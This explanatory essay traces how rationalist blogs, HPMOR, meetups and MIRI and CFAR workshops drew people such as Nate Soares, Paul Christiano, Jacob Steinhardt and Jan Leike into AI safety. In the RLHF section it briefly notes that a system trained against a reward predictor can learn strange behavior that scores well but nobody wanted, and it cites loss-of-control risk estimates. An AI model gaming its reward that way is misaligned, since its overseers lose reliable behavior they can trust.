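# How early rationalist blogs, fiction and workshops brought people into AI safety

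## What were the early rationalist channels, and what counts as entering through one?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment, which means making those systems pursue intended goals. Many people who became prominent in the field after 2014 first encountered it through the rationalist community, the people who gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong to study and practice better reasoning. A Harry Potter fan fiction, local meetups, visiting fellowships and workshops developed around the two blogs, and people often moved from one to the next.

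The rationalist community came to supply researchers to AI safety mostly because of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In July 2000 he and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013. Recruitment was an open aim of the rationalist blogs, though never the only one. According to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky told the futurist mailing list SL4 in April 2003 that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract their attention with a book on rationality. In the 2009 essay *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, on Read the Sequences, he wrote that after years of getting stuck he had turned to "the job of creating rationalists", and that it was fine if some of them took no interest in his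 own project.

### The channels in order of date

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog on how to bring beliefs closer to reality despite failings such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. It had a few dozen authors, but most posts came from Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, according to its *About* page. In November and December 2008 the two debated on the blog whether an AI might improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind, so readers who came for the psychology of bias could come across AI risk without looking for it.

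Yudkowsky's essays from these years, first on Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, make up the Sequences, a series on reasoning and AI that he finished in April 2009. The ebook edition that Bensinger (2015) announced in *Rationality* contained 333 of the essays and ran to about 600,000 words. Bensinger compared the originals to a looping web with no agreed place to start, and many readers just followed the links.

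Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in February 2009 and added his old posts to it. Some of the first users came from SL4, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. The main novelty was that readers who earned enough votes from other users could publish posts themselves, so an unknown student could become known. *About Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009) described the site as a place for "refining the art of human rationality" and did not mention AI. AI was off limits as a topic until after April of that year. The Institute's (SIAI's) appeal for summer interns, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, went up that spring under a special exemption. Still, the Institute described LessWrong as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" in a list of accomplishments for 2009, which Timelines quotes.

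The visiting fellowships followed within months. The Institute had run a summer intern program in 2008, and in the summer of 2009 it put fifteen LessWrong users in a large house in Santa Clara, California, to work on projects about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Anna Salamon then invited applications on a rolling basis in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009). The Institute paid for room, board and, if needed, airfare, but no other stipend. In *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), Salamon told applicants for the following summer that stays lasted from a week to three months. Applicants only had to send a short email, and Salamon urged people who doubted they were good enough to send one anyway.

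*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a Harry who was raised on science and tries to understand the wizarding world through reason. He published it online in installments from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. It reached people who would never have read a blog about cognitive bias, and some of them went on to read the essays. One commenter under Bensinger's announcement said that the friends most eager to read the Sequences were those who already loved the story.

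Local meetups, which spread quickly in 2010 and 2011, brought readers together in person. According to *Starting a LW meet-up is easy*, a host had to pick a time and place, announce them on LessWrong about a week ahead, and turn up with a sign. Notices from the spring of 2011 announced meetups in Bangalore, Buenos Aires, Edinburgh, Melbourne and other cities. In *Towards a Bay Area Less Wrong Community*, Lucas Sloan reported in March 2011 that seven people came to the first meetup he organized in Berkeley and about forty came to one eight months later. The Berkeley meetups were more important than their size alone would indicate, because the Institute was close by and regulars could get to know its staff.

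The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) has taught reasoning techniques at workshops since 2012. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists CFAR's founders as Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch. CFAR grew out of the Institute, whose staff called it the "Rationality Group" until they announced the new name in May 2012. A trial "minicamp" had already taken place in the summer of 2011. SPARC, a summer program for mathematically gifted high school students, first ran from 6 to 13 August 2012, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*.

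MIRI's research workshops were narrower. Four people attended the one that MIRI (2013) counts as its first, from 11 to 18 November 2012: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google. They worked on probabilistic logic, looking for a way for a system to reason about its own beliefs without running into the classical paradoxes of self-reference. MIRI expected eight more participants for a second workshop in April 2013. The mathematics made the workshops much harder to enter than a meetup or a short fellowship. The change was deliberate. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute asked donors to support a move "from a movement-building phase into a research phase". From 2015, MIRI and CFAR also ran a joint summer fellows program that combined CFAR's reasoning classes with several days of alignment research.

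By then the older channels were fading. HPMOR had ended, and activity on LessWrong fell steadily through 2015 and 2016, with some users declaring the site dead. Bloom (2019) recounts in *A brief history of LessWrong* that a new team under Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017.

### Four steps in an entry route

Because so many channels fed into one another, "I entered through LessWrong" can mean several things. The speaker may have first read about AI risk there, been convinced by the arguments there after knowing about the risk for years, or met a future employer in the comments. These events often happen years apart.

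First contact is when a person first meets the idea of AI risk or the rationalist community. Persuasion is when they come to think AI risk is important enough to act on. Recruitment is when they get a post, a grant or a collaboration in the field. A person who stays counts as a lasting contributor if they still work mainly on AI safety ten or more years after first contact. Anyone whose first contact came before December 2016 has now had time to qualify. A person's entry route is the whole chain from first hearing of AI risk to working on it.

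In 2011, a roommate sends HPMOR to Mara, an invented student. Through the author's other writing she learns that some people worry about AI, but she finds the idea far-fetched. A year later she goes to a meetup to meet people, loses a long argument there, and leaves convinced. In 2013 MIRI invites her to a research workshop because she is good at logic, and a collaboration that begins there turns into a paid job. Over the next decade she nearly leaves the field twice, but each time the steady criticism she gets on her LessWrong posts persuades her that the work is worth continuing. Asked in 2026 how she got into the field, Mara answers "LessWrong", although the site helped keep her in the field rather than bring her into it. A survey of where people first heard of AI risk would list her under HPMOR, and MIRI could fairly count her as a workshop recruit.

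In real cases too, people can first encounter the subject through one channel and be persuaded through another. Under Salamon's 2009 call, an eighteen-year-old reader commented that after many essays and videos about the subject "the seriousness just never really hit my brain". That began to change when the reader discovered that people were working on the problem as a real one. First contact had come through reading, but persuasion, if it came, owed something to seeing other people take the arguments seriously.

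People can also become convinced that AI is dangerous before they reach the channel where they start writing about it. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* describes a writer who was persuaded that AI was dangerous by default through arguments on SL4, years before Overcoming Bias existed. The writer read the Sequences as they came out, but began posting in earnest about AI safety only after LessWrong's relaunch. LessWrong gave the writer an audience and a community but was not the source of the conviction.

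### Which evidence counts for most

Posts written at the time are the best evidence, because their writers did not yet know how things would turn out. For example, *Singularity Summit* (2010), which the charity evaluator GiveWell published on its blog on 29 June, says that "my only knowledge of this issue" came from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and conversations with the Institute's president, Michael Vassar. This shows where the writer had learned about the issue by that date, but not whether the writer was persuaded. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell explained on LessWrong why the organization did not plan to recommend the Institute to donors. That doesn't settle the question either, since a person can take AI risk seriously and still think a particular charity is a poor choice for donations.

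Dated records of events, such as lists of workshop participants, belong in the same class if someone made them at the time. Records made later can be less reliable. For example, MIRI's later list, *Research Workshops*, gives the April 2013 workshop the same title and eight names as the one held that July. MIRI's March 2013 post lists twelve people for April, seven of whom, including Christiano, are missing from the later entry. The March post deserves more trust, but it names the people MIRI expected, and someone may have dropped out.

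Old web pages also change after publication. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay on creating rationalists now refers to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a name that did not exist until 2013. Salamon's 2009 call for fellows now gives an email address at intelligence.org, a domain MIRI began using in February 2013. Neither edit changes the substance, but a dated copy from elsewhere is useful. One exists for Salamon's call, which a reader forwarded to SL4 on 1 December 2009.

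Later interviews and recollections come next. They are often the only evidence of persuasion, because few people record a change of mind on the day it happens. But people remember dates and sequence poorly, and someone who has told a story many times tends to make it neater. The SL4 veteran calls the timeline around CFAR's founding "fuzzy" and admits to having forgotten how the whole thing began. Such an account is good evidence that an argument on a mailing list convinced someone, but weak evidence of the year in which events happened.

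Surveys are weaker evidence of how a particular person entered than that person's own account, because respondents are usually anonymous and a single answer has to stand for the whole route. They can show how common each channel was, including among people who never wrote about themselves, but the results depend on who answered and which step the question was about. Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* records that when MIRI asked nearly every donor who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come into contact with it, four named HPMOR. Those answers concern first contact among donors and are not evidence about researchers.

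Other people's claims about someone's route rank last as evidence. The Institute's statement that many visiting fellows discovered it through LessWrong is plausible, and its staff were in a position to know, but they named nobody and made the claim in a list of their own accomplishments. In a 2011 comment, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor...*, a supporter reported that a philosophy student at Rutgers had benefited greatly from discussions with the Institute's staff. The date counts in the comment's favor, but the testimony is second-hand and concerns help with academic work, which is not the same as joining a field.

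The ranking changes slightly depending on the step. For recruitment, a dated staff announcement or participant list is better evidence than anyone's memory. For persuasion, a candid interview ten years later can be better evidence than a list from the week itself, which shows only that a person attended. Critch, for instance, was on MIRI's list for April 2013 but had co-founded CFAR the year before, so the workshop cannot have been his introduction to the community. No document can prove that someone would have stayed out of the field without a particular channel.

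A person counts as having entered through a rationalist channel only if they became prominent in AI safety after 2014, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a public that had never seen the blogs. Their own words or a dated record must also document the route, at least for the step in question. Being friends with rationalists, living in Berkeley or having a LessWrong account is not enough.

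The rule leaves out people who read everything and joined the field but never wrote about how they came to it. People who arrive through a blog are probably more likely than most to write about themselves, so the documented cases may well make reading look more important, relative to meetups and workshops, than it was.

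## How did readers of the rationalist blogs become AI safety researchers?

Nate Soares wrote about his move into AI safety as it happened. At the end of 2012 he was a software engineer at Google who had just begun to read LessWrong seriously, and in June 2015 he took charge of MIRI. He described the change in mid-2013, before he had done any research, and again in January 2014, a few weeks after his first MIRI workshop. His case comes first because the people who went into universities and AI companies left much thinner records.

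### Soares's two accounts

The account from 2013 is a comment Soares wrote in the welcome thread that LessWrong opened for newcomers that July. He signed it as Nate and said he was 23 and had studied computer science and economics before going to work at Google. Someone replied to ask how to pronounce "So8res", the username Soares used when he posted in January 2014. In that later post he named the same two subjects and the same employer, and gave his birth year as 1989, which is consistent with the age in the comment.

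By his own account, Soares came across the community's writing several times before it had any effect. In 2008 he found Yudkowsky's essays on quantum physics on Overcoming Bias, read the ones published so far, and moved on. He probably left months before Yudkowsky and Hanson began debating AI there that November. In 2010 he found HPMOR, noticed its links to LessWrong and looked around the site, but "nothing came of it". Early in 2012 he came across the quantum physics essays again, this time on LessWrong, realized why they seemed familiar, and left again.

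Several things brought him back late that year. LessWrong kept turning up in his search results while he was relearning mathematics and writing about how people could think more clearly. Around the same time, he heard about new chapters of HPMOR, which reminded him where he had seen the site before. Less than a year later, he wrote that he was "not exactly sure how everything fell into place".

This time Soares read the Sequences quickly and found that some of them expressed what he had been trying to write himself. They also introduced him to "unfriendly AI", the site's term for AI whose goals conflict with human ones. He had taken university courses in AI and had assumed such AI was centuries away. He wrote that he needed no convincing, because he had never considered the problem. Until then he had planned to improve the world by redesigning government, but the new problem overshadowed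 that plan overnight.

In January 2014 he covered the same years in a few lines. He wrote that he had read the Sequences a year earlier, after a "roundabout, almost comical" route, and had somehow missed the whole idea of existential risk until then. He didn't mention HPMOR, Overcoming Bias or the search results. These omissions are no reason to doubt the July comment, because the January post was mainly about how he had studied, and he promised to explain in a later post how he had become interested. But anyone who read only the January post would know him only as a reader of the Sequences.

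The two accounts don't quite match on when he started donating. In July he was looking for a way to help "beyond donating to MIRI", which suggests he already gave money. In January he wrote that he had started donating five months earlier, in about August. He may have meant in July only that donating was the obvious way to help, and a difference of a few weeks matters little.

The accounts also differ on how quickly he was persuaded. In the July account, the danger became clear to him almost at once, but in January he wrote that he had needed some time to come to terms with what he had read. Both can be true, since he seems to have accepted the argument immediately and then taken several months to decide what to do about it. His persuasion therefore took much of the first half of 2013 and can't be attributed to a single essay or day.

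Soares wrote both accounts for LessWrong readers, who were bound to enjoy a story in which their site changed someone's life, and in January he said he hoped to inspire others to follow his path. His dates and hours are therefore easier to trust than the drama of his conversion. But the July comment includes awkward details, such as three visits that led nowhere, and these make his account of the conversion more believable because someone making up a tidy story would be unlikely to include them.

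### From evening study to running MIRI

Soares estimated that he studied for just under 500 hours from 11 August to 12 December 2013 while keeping his job. On a normal weekday he studied for an hour and a half in the morning, half an hour at lunch and three or four hours in the evening, and at weekends he studied for eight to twelve hours a day. That came to 30 to 40 hours a week, except in November, when he was also writing a novel and managed 5 to 15. His weekly figures add up to about 420 to 600 hours, so his estimate is believable.

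He started seven textbooks in that time and finished five. Two of the seven, on cognitive science and on human biases, turned out to have little to do with MIRI's research. The rest covered category theory, set theory, model theory, computability and the logic of provability, which deals with what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. He also worked through MIRI's papers and wrote summaries of two. When he couldn't solve an exercise, he put it aside and later restated it in his own words. If that failed, he asked for help on a public question site for mathematics. He had been good at mathematics in high school, but he had taken only two courses in a mathematics department at university and had never formally studied logic.

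Soares also posted reviews of the books on LessWrong as he finished them, so other users could watch him learn. In January, one user told him they had followed his progress with growing excitement. Soares thought this visibility had helped. He wrote that he had "successfully signaled my competence and my drive to the right people", but he didn't name them or say how he came to be invited to the workshop.

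MIRI invited him to the first two days of its December workshop on logic, probability and reflection, with the option of staying longer if things went well, which they did. He helped Benja Fallenstein find a result about "tiling agents", agents that design successors and need good reason to trust them. Such trust is difficult because, by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent that accepts only successors whose reasoning it can prove sound will therefore accept only those that reason more weakly than it does. Over many generations, the agents can trust less and less.

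The work strained him. By his own estimate, his performance at Google slipped from "exemplary" to "good". He also lost a little weight and twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep. In the weeks before the workshop he worried that he would know too little and make a fool of himself.

In January 2014 MIRI asked Soares to become a research associate. A commenter explained that this meant an unpaid collaborator, and expected MIRI's future hires to spend time as associates first. Soares did so, and became a full-time researcher on 1 April 2014. Around January 2015 he reported that he had written twelve papers, nine of them as main author, and had compiled MIRI's technical agenda. He became executive director on 1 June 2015, as he announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that month. He later became MIRI's president, and in 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone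 Dies*, a book for general readers on the danger of superhuman AI.

He went from seriously reading the Sequences to a full-time job in about fifteen months, and was leading the organization a little over a year later. The field's small size probably helped him advance so quickly. MIRI had held its first research workshop only thirteen months before the one he attended.

### How a count would classify Soares

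If a survey allowed each person only one answer for how they came into AI safety, Soares's answer would depend almost entirely on the survey's wording.

| Question | Soares's answer | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Where did you first read anything by this community? | Overcoming Bias | 2008 |
| What first led you to LessWrong? | HPMOR | 2010 |
| What brought you back to LessWrong? | Search results, news of HPMOR and a memory of the quantum physics essays | Late 2012 |
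| What convinced you that AI was dangerous? | The Sequences | Late 2012 or early 2013 |
| Who gave you your first role in the field? | MIRI, after a workshop | January 2014 |

Each answer is correct, but the channel that gets credit depends on which row is counted. It would be better to ask about each step separately, even though the channel totals will then exceed the number of people. A single heading such as "LessWrong" would group Soares with someone who found the site by accident and was persuaded in a week. Crediting every channel he encountered would give his 2010 visit, after which he forgot about the site, as much weight as the reading that changed his career.

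A survey of HPMOR's readers in 2011 would have counted him as a young programmer who had visited LessWrong because of the story but hadn't stayed. Two years later he was involved with MIRI, and HPMOR had played a part, mainly as a reminder. It is impossible to know whether he would have come back without it. The search results might have been enough, since he was writing about subjects that LessWrong covered. HPMOR therefore contributed to his path, but counting him as someone it recruited goes beyond what he claimed.

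### Paul Christiano's posts, and the work that followed

Paul Christiano, the researcher best known for training AI on human feedback, was posting on LessWrong by December 2010, while he was an undergraduate at MIT. His 20 December post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, drew 129 comments, and he followed it two days later with *Motivating Optimization Processes*.

A posting date shows only the latest he could have found the site, since many people read for months or years before they write anything. The title of the earlier post also suggests that he was already familiar with the idea of unfriendly AI, because it takes the idea for granted and moves on to what someone might do with such a system. The dates don't show where he first came across the idea or whether he already thought it urgent. Many LessWrong users enjoyed the puzzle without changing their plans.

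Christiano's recruitment is better documented and had happened by November 2012, when he took part in MIRI's first research workshop. He was already training as a researcher and went back to Berkeley to continue, while Soares came to the workshops from outside research and left with a path to a job.

He stayed in its theory of computing group for several more years, and during that time people who cared about AI risk sought his advice. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, a funder that had begun as a GiveWell project, spoke with him on 2 May 2015 and recorded the discussion in *A conversation with Paul Christiano* (2015). Christiano thought that faster progress in AI might leave society less prepared for advanced systems, but he was highly uncertain about the overall effect on existential risk. He favored broad improvements to the field, such as bringing in more talented researchers. A major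 funder was therefore treating him as an authority two years before he finished his doctorate, so the doctorate alone can't explain his standing. His posts and his work with MIRI may well have helped, though the notes don't include Beckstead's reasons for choosing him.

Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, outlined Christiano's next few years in an interview with him. After completing a PhD in learning theory in 2017, Christiano went to OpenAI to work on alignment and eventually ran its language model alignment team. He also helped found the SPARC summer program and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions.

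Christiano made his name with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula that awards points, and the system learns to collect as many as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano and five co-authors replaced the formula with human judgment. A person watches two short video clips of the system's behavior and chooses the better one. A neural network learns from many such choices to predict what people will prefer, and the system learns to behave in ways the network predicts they will like. The researchers used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but very hard to specify with a formula.

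Co-author Jan Leike explained the method's main weakness in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). If people stop giving feedback partway through, the system keeps learning and reaches situations the predictor wasn't trained on. The predictor still awards points there with full confidence, so the system can learn strange behavior that scores well but nobody wanted. AI companies later used the same basic method to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT.

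Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced him as the inventor of the technique. This slightly overstates his role, since the paper had six authors. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, more cautiously credits him with "foundational work" on it. After leaving OpenAI, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align advanced systems, and headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The Foundation appointed him to its board in September 2026. Its announcement listed him as a senior technical adviser at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and said that he would take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. In November 2026 Patel described him as head of the Alignment Research Center.

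Christiano is plainly a lasting contributor, since he joined the OpenAI board almost sixteen years after his 2010 posts. His subject has stayed much the same. In September 2026, he put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). There is good evidence for his route through the rationalist community from the end of 2010 onward, but what came before is still uncertain.

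### Jacob Steinhardt's reasons for choosing AI

In a LessWrong thread where people could ask one another anything, someone asked a Stanford graduate student in AI whether the hope of contributing to a positive "singularity" had weighed heavily in the choice of field. The singularity is the idea that self-improving machines could transform the world faster than people can follow. The student is very probably Jacob Steinhardt, who has a long-standing LessWrong account, jsteinhardt. He did his graduate work at Stanford and was a 2012 fellow of the Hertz Foundation, which supports doctoral students in science, according to the foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*. These details don't prove that he is the student, and what follows depends on that identification.

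The student answered that such considerations had been a factor, but the main reason was that AI seemed certain to change a great deal in a wide variety of scenarios, "whether or not a singularity occurs". Software safety partly influenced which problems the student worked on, but technical importance influenced the choice more. The student thought this was mostly the right approach, even for someone who cared a fair amount about safety.

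Soares dropped one life plan for another because of what he had read, whereas Steinhardt, if the comment is his, would have had good reason to go into AI even if nobody had ever worried about a singularity. At most, LessWrong could have strengthened his reasons for that choice and slightly influenced which problems he worked on afterward. He also said that learning more about mainstream AI had greatly changed his beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of what people can do, and that graduate school had changed them further even though he had already read many papers.

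The person asking was deciding whether to apply for a PhD, and the answer was encouraging about learning mainstream AI. A reader who shared the community's concerns could go to LessWrong for career advice and come away with a reason to go to graduate school, an influence that a survey of first contact would miss.

Steinhardt later explained more fully why he cares about the subject in *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He expected AI to transform society in the coming decades and perhaps to automate almost all human labor. For this to go well, he argued, people need better forecasts of what AI will be able to do, better tools for understanding and aligning it, and a community ready to respond. He wanted to help with all of these, "starting from a foundation of basic research". Much as in the Stanford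 comment, he based his case for safety on the size of AI's likely effects, without relying on a particular story about machines that improve themselves.

By then he was an assistant professor at Berkeley, where he worked on how to make machine learning reliable and how systems could learn human values. Like Christiano, he advised Open Philanthropy. In October 2024 he posted the founders' letter for Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that develops tools for examining AI systems. In March 2025 he posted on LessWrong about a tool for analyzing long records of what AI agents do.

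While still a student, Steinhardt also tried to bring others into the field. *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $88,050 for SPARC under his name. In his proposal, he argued that the effects of AI would depend partly on who built it, so the next generation of researchers should be thoughtful and conscious of safety. Christiano had helped found the same program. Both men were therefore recruiting for the field early in their own careers, which makes it hard to separate the people these channels produced from the people who ran them.

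The Stanford comment shows that Steinhardt, a LessWrong participant, gave AI risk some weight in choosing a career. None of the evidence here shows where he first heard about the subject, or that LessWrong made him an AI safety researcher.

### What Jan Leike read in 2012

Of the four, Jan Leike is the hardest to link to the rationalist blogs. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he dated his interest in AGI and its safety to around 2012, when he was doing a master's degree, working on software verification and wondering what to do with his career. He said he was "reading a whole bunch of stuff online" at the time, but didn't say what he read.

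Leike could plausibly have learned about AGI safety from LessWrong. In 2012 it was one of the few places on the internet where people argued about the subject at length, and Yudkowsky's essays were easy to find. But he could just as easily have learned about it from MIRI's papers, Bostrom's articles or the work of Marcus Hutter, the AI theorist who became his doctoral supervisor. When Wiblin asked him in 2018 how he had got to DeepMind, he started with his degree in Freiburg, went on to his doctorate in Australia and didn't name a website.

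Leike did name one thing that excited him, Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI predicts what will happen by averaging over every computer program that might be producing what it observes, giving more weight to simpler programs. It then chooses the actions that should bring the most reward in the long run. Nobody can build it, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, but people can prove theorems about it. That appealed to Leike before the success of deep learning, when it was unclear what kind of system might lead to AGI. His thesis included a proof that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense, because its behavior depends on an arbitrary choice in how it measures simplicity.

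Leike came into contact with MIRI through his doctorate. AIXI considers only computable worlds, but it is not computable itself, so it cannot consider a world that contains another agent like itself. Leike and researchers at MIRI defined a variant that can, and showed that such agents eventually learn to predict one another. This work was close to the puzzles about self-reference that Soares had studied in 2013.

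The joint work probably should not count as entry through a rationalist channel. Leike had already been interested in AGI safety for some time and had a doctoral position in the subject, and nothing in his account connects the collaboration with a blog, a meetup or a workshop. His later jobs came from outside the collaboration. He spent about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research center at Oxford, and then joined DeepMind, where the technical safety team was so small that all three of the company's founders interviewed him.

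Leike therefore does not meet the rule for inclusion, although he is certainly a lasting contributor. After four years at DeepMind, he moved to OpenAI in early 2021 (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*) and later co-led a team there that aimed to align systems much smarter than people. He joined Anthropic in May 2024 (MDWiki, *Jan Leike*), and his team there has worked on aligning an AI that could itself do alignment research. A statement from him about what he read in 2012 could move him into the documented group. Without one, adding him to a list of LessWrong's successes would be guesswork, based on how much "reading online in 2012" sounds like LessWrong.

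### Where they learned the work

Soares depended on the rationalist community at nearly every stage. He became convinced that AI safety mattered by reading its essays, used MIRI's papers as a syllabus, and showed what he was learning on LessWrong. The people who had persuaded him also decided whether he was good enough to do the work. MIRI tested him for two days, kept him on for the rest of the workshop and eventually hired him. Most laboratories would have rejected him because he had only bachelor's degrees and no record of research.

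The others could get work without MIRI's approval. Christiano was in Berkeley's theory group and then at OpenAI, Steinhardt was at Stanford and got a faculty post, and Leike did his doctorate under Hutter. Christiano's path was the most like Soares's, because he had worked with MIRI and was advising a funder about AI risk well before he had a job in the field. But he learned to do research at a university, and he could have had a career in theoretical computer science if he had lost interest in AI.

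Leike thought their way was safer. In 2018 he told Wiblin and Harris that people who tried early on to do AI safety research independently "tend not to be very successful", and that many rushed into safety work before they had the skills. He said a company would usually want a PhD before hiring someone as a researcher. He made an exception for MIRI's mathematical work, but thought the right background for that would probably still be something like a PhD in logic.

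Soares had managed without one in 2013, and he told his readers that it was less difficult than they might think. One of them replied that they were already trying to follow the same path. But Soares was writing just after he had succeeded, whereas Leike had watched other people try before he gave his warning. People who studied for 500 hours and never got an invitation had little reason to write about it, so nobody knows how many there were. Soares's case therefore proves that the route was possible, but not how likely it was to work.

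Leike was as much a theorist as Soares when he finished his doctorate, so the difference between them wasn't one of theory versus practical engineering either. Leike later thought he had got lost in technical details that mattered mainly for publishing papers. He changed direction after DeepMind's game-playing systems showed how far neural networks could go with reinforcement learning. There was little theory about such systems for him to build on, but researchers could run experiments on them right away. By 2019 he believed that anyone working on alignment should be inside the projects that build AGI, and his academic record had already got him into one. Soares had learned from MIRI's papers the logic it needed, and his first job in the field was there.

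## Did a Harry Potter fan fiction bring people into the field?

Soares went back to LessWrong in 2012 partly because he had heard about new chapters of HPMOR, but for him the story was little more than a reminder. Some younger researchers give it much more credit, even though it is not openly about AI.

### From Hogwarts to AI risk

HPMOR covers a single school year in 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words, and is longer than the ebook of the Sequences. In this version, Harry's aunt and her husband, an Oxford professor, have taught him at home. At Hogwarts he runs experiments on magic with Hermione Granger and Draco Malfoy. He also learns to transform part of an object, which other wizards believe is impossible, by thinking harder about physics than they do. Readers learn a good deal of cognitive science from the story, much of it about how people fool themselves.

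Harry thinks about problems on a very large scale. He regards death as an enemy that people should defeat, and by the close of the story he plans to shut the wizards' prison and heal the sick with the Philosopher's Stone. Near the end, prophecies suggest that he may endanger the world, so Voldemort forces him to swear a magically binding vow never to risk destroying it. By then, readers have had plenty of practice with the ideas that one very capable mind could end everything and that someone who notices a danger should act even if respectable people ignore it. Both ideas make it easier to take AI risk seriously, but the case for AI risk also needs a technical argument about machines, which the story doesn't provide.

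The story contains at least one hidden reference to AI. A magic mirror at Hogwarts is inscribed, backwards, with a promise to show your "coherent extrapolated volition". Yudkowsky had used that phrase in 2004 for a goal he proposed for advanced AI, which was to do roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Anyone who looked up the phrase would have found writing about AI safety.

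Yudkowsky serialized the story on FanFiction.Net under the pen name "Less Wrong", which made his other work easy to find. Readers who searched for that name found the blog, where an early ban on discussing AI had ended the year before the story began.

In 2015 Yudkowsky told Vice that he had been reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction when the plot of HPMOR "spontaneously burped itself into existence inside my mind". He said that if he had to rationalize the choice afterward, he would point out that the Potter world suits a curious thinker and that many potential readers already know it. The plot may well have come to him unplanned, but he had hoped since 2003 to attract programmers with a book on rationality, and he used HPMOR to ask its readers for donations to CFAR.

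James Miller, an economist at Smith College who knew Yudkowsky, called HPMOR an "excellent marketing strategy" in his 2012 book *Singularity Rising*. He thought its lessons in reasoning might get readers past their initial skepticism of a warning that sounded like pseudoscience. He also thought the strategy "profoundly arrogant", since it assumed that people who became more rational would come to agree with Yudkowsky. Miller agreed with Yudkowsky anyway, and had given money to the Singularity Institute.

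### Sonia Joseph's search for the author

Sonia Joseph first read HPMOR at 14 and read it four times in her teens. Bloomberg Businessweek (2023) described her as an ambitious, neurodivergent Indian American who felt out of place at her high school in suburban Massachusetts. She told the magazine that HPMOR "very much appeals to smart outsiders".

She then looked up the author's other writing and found that he had argued since the early 2000s that hostile AI could destroy humanity within decades. She also found the people who took him seriously. Her interest in rationalism also drew her toward effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. She went on to work in AI safety, and in 2025 she was the lead author of a toolkit for studying how AI models that process images and video work internally.

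By 2023 Joseph was also speaking critically of the community, so she had less reason to flatter it. Most people who credit HPMOR are still on good terms with other rationalists and may enjoy repeating a favorite story about how they all arrived. Joseph's account is good evidence that HPMOR introduced her to Yudkowsky and led her to look for his other work. It is weaker evidence that the story persuaded her, because a teenager can love a story and be curious about its author without accepting what he says about AI.

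### Alex Turner and Neel Nanda

Around 2021, Alex Turner gave a talk to computer science students at Grinnell College. In the script, *Transcript*, he offered the advice he would have given himself in 2012. He warned that it would sound silly and told them to read HPMOR.

Turner said that as a student at Grinnell he had chased things other people had convinced him he wanted. He thought he wanted a fancy car, though he didn't even like driving. HPMOR let him see the world through the eyes of someone who cared about it deeply and worked out how to improve it. He said this didn't mean having stronger feelings. Nobody can feel nine million times worse about nine million starving strangers than about one starving brother, so Turner concluded that he should ignore his feelings on questions of scale and estimate where he could do the most good.

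Turner compared learning from HPMOR, rather than a textbook, to taking Grinnell's introductory programming course, which starts with lab exercises and leaves the theory for later. The novel gave him something closer to practice, while his cognitive psychology classes at the college hadn't even made him realize that he should try to think better.

But HPMOR didn't introduce him to AI risk. In 2014 he saw a news story in which Elon Musk worried about extinction from AI, rolled his eyes and kept scrolling. In 2018 he ignored the news coverage, looked for the best arguments on each side and decided that his first reaction had been completely wrong. That summer he designed a way to limit an AI agent's side effects by penalizing it for changing how well it could pursue other goals. He was finishing a dissertation on reducing extinction risk from AI when he gave the talk, and by 2024 he was a research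 scientist at Google DeepMind, according to his profile on GreaterWrong.

Turner first came across AI risk in a news story, and was persuaded by arguments he read four years later. He credits HPMOR with giving him a desire to do as much good as he could and a habit of checking opinions he had never examined, which made it possible for those arguments to persuade him. He didn't tell the students when he had read the book, so we can't tell from the talk how directly it led to his being persuaded. He was also trying to get them to read a very long book, which gave him a reason to emphasize its benefits. Still, he admitted that they could get the same benefits in other ways and that some of them might not get any.

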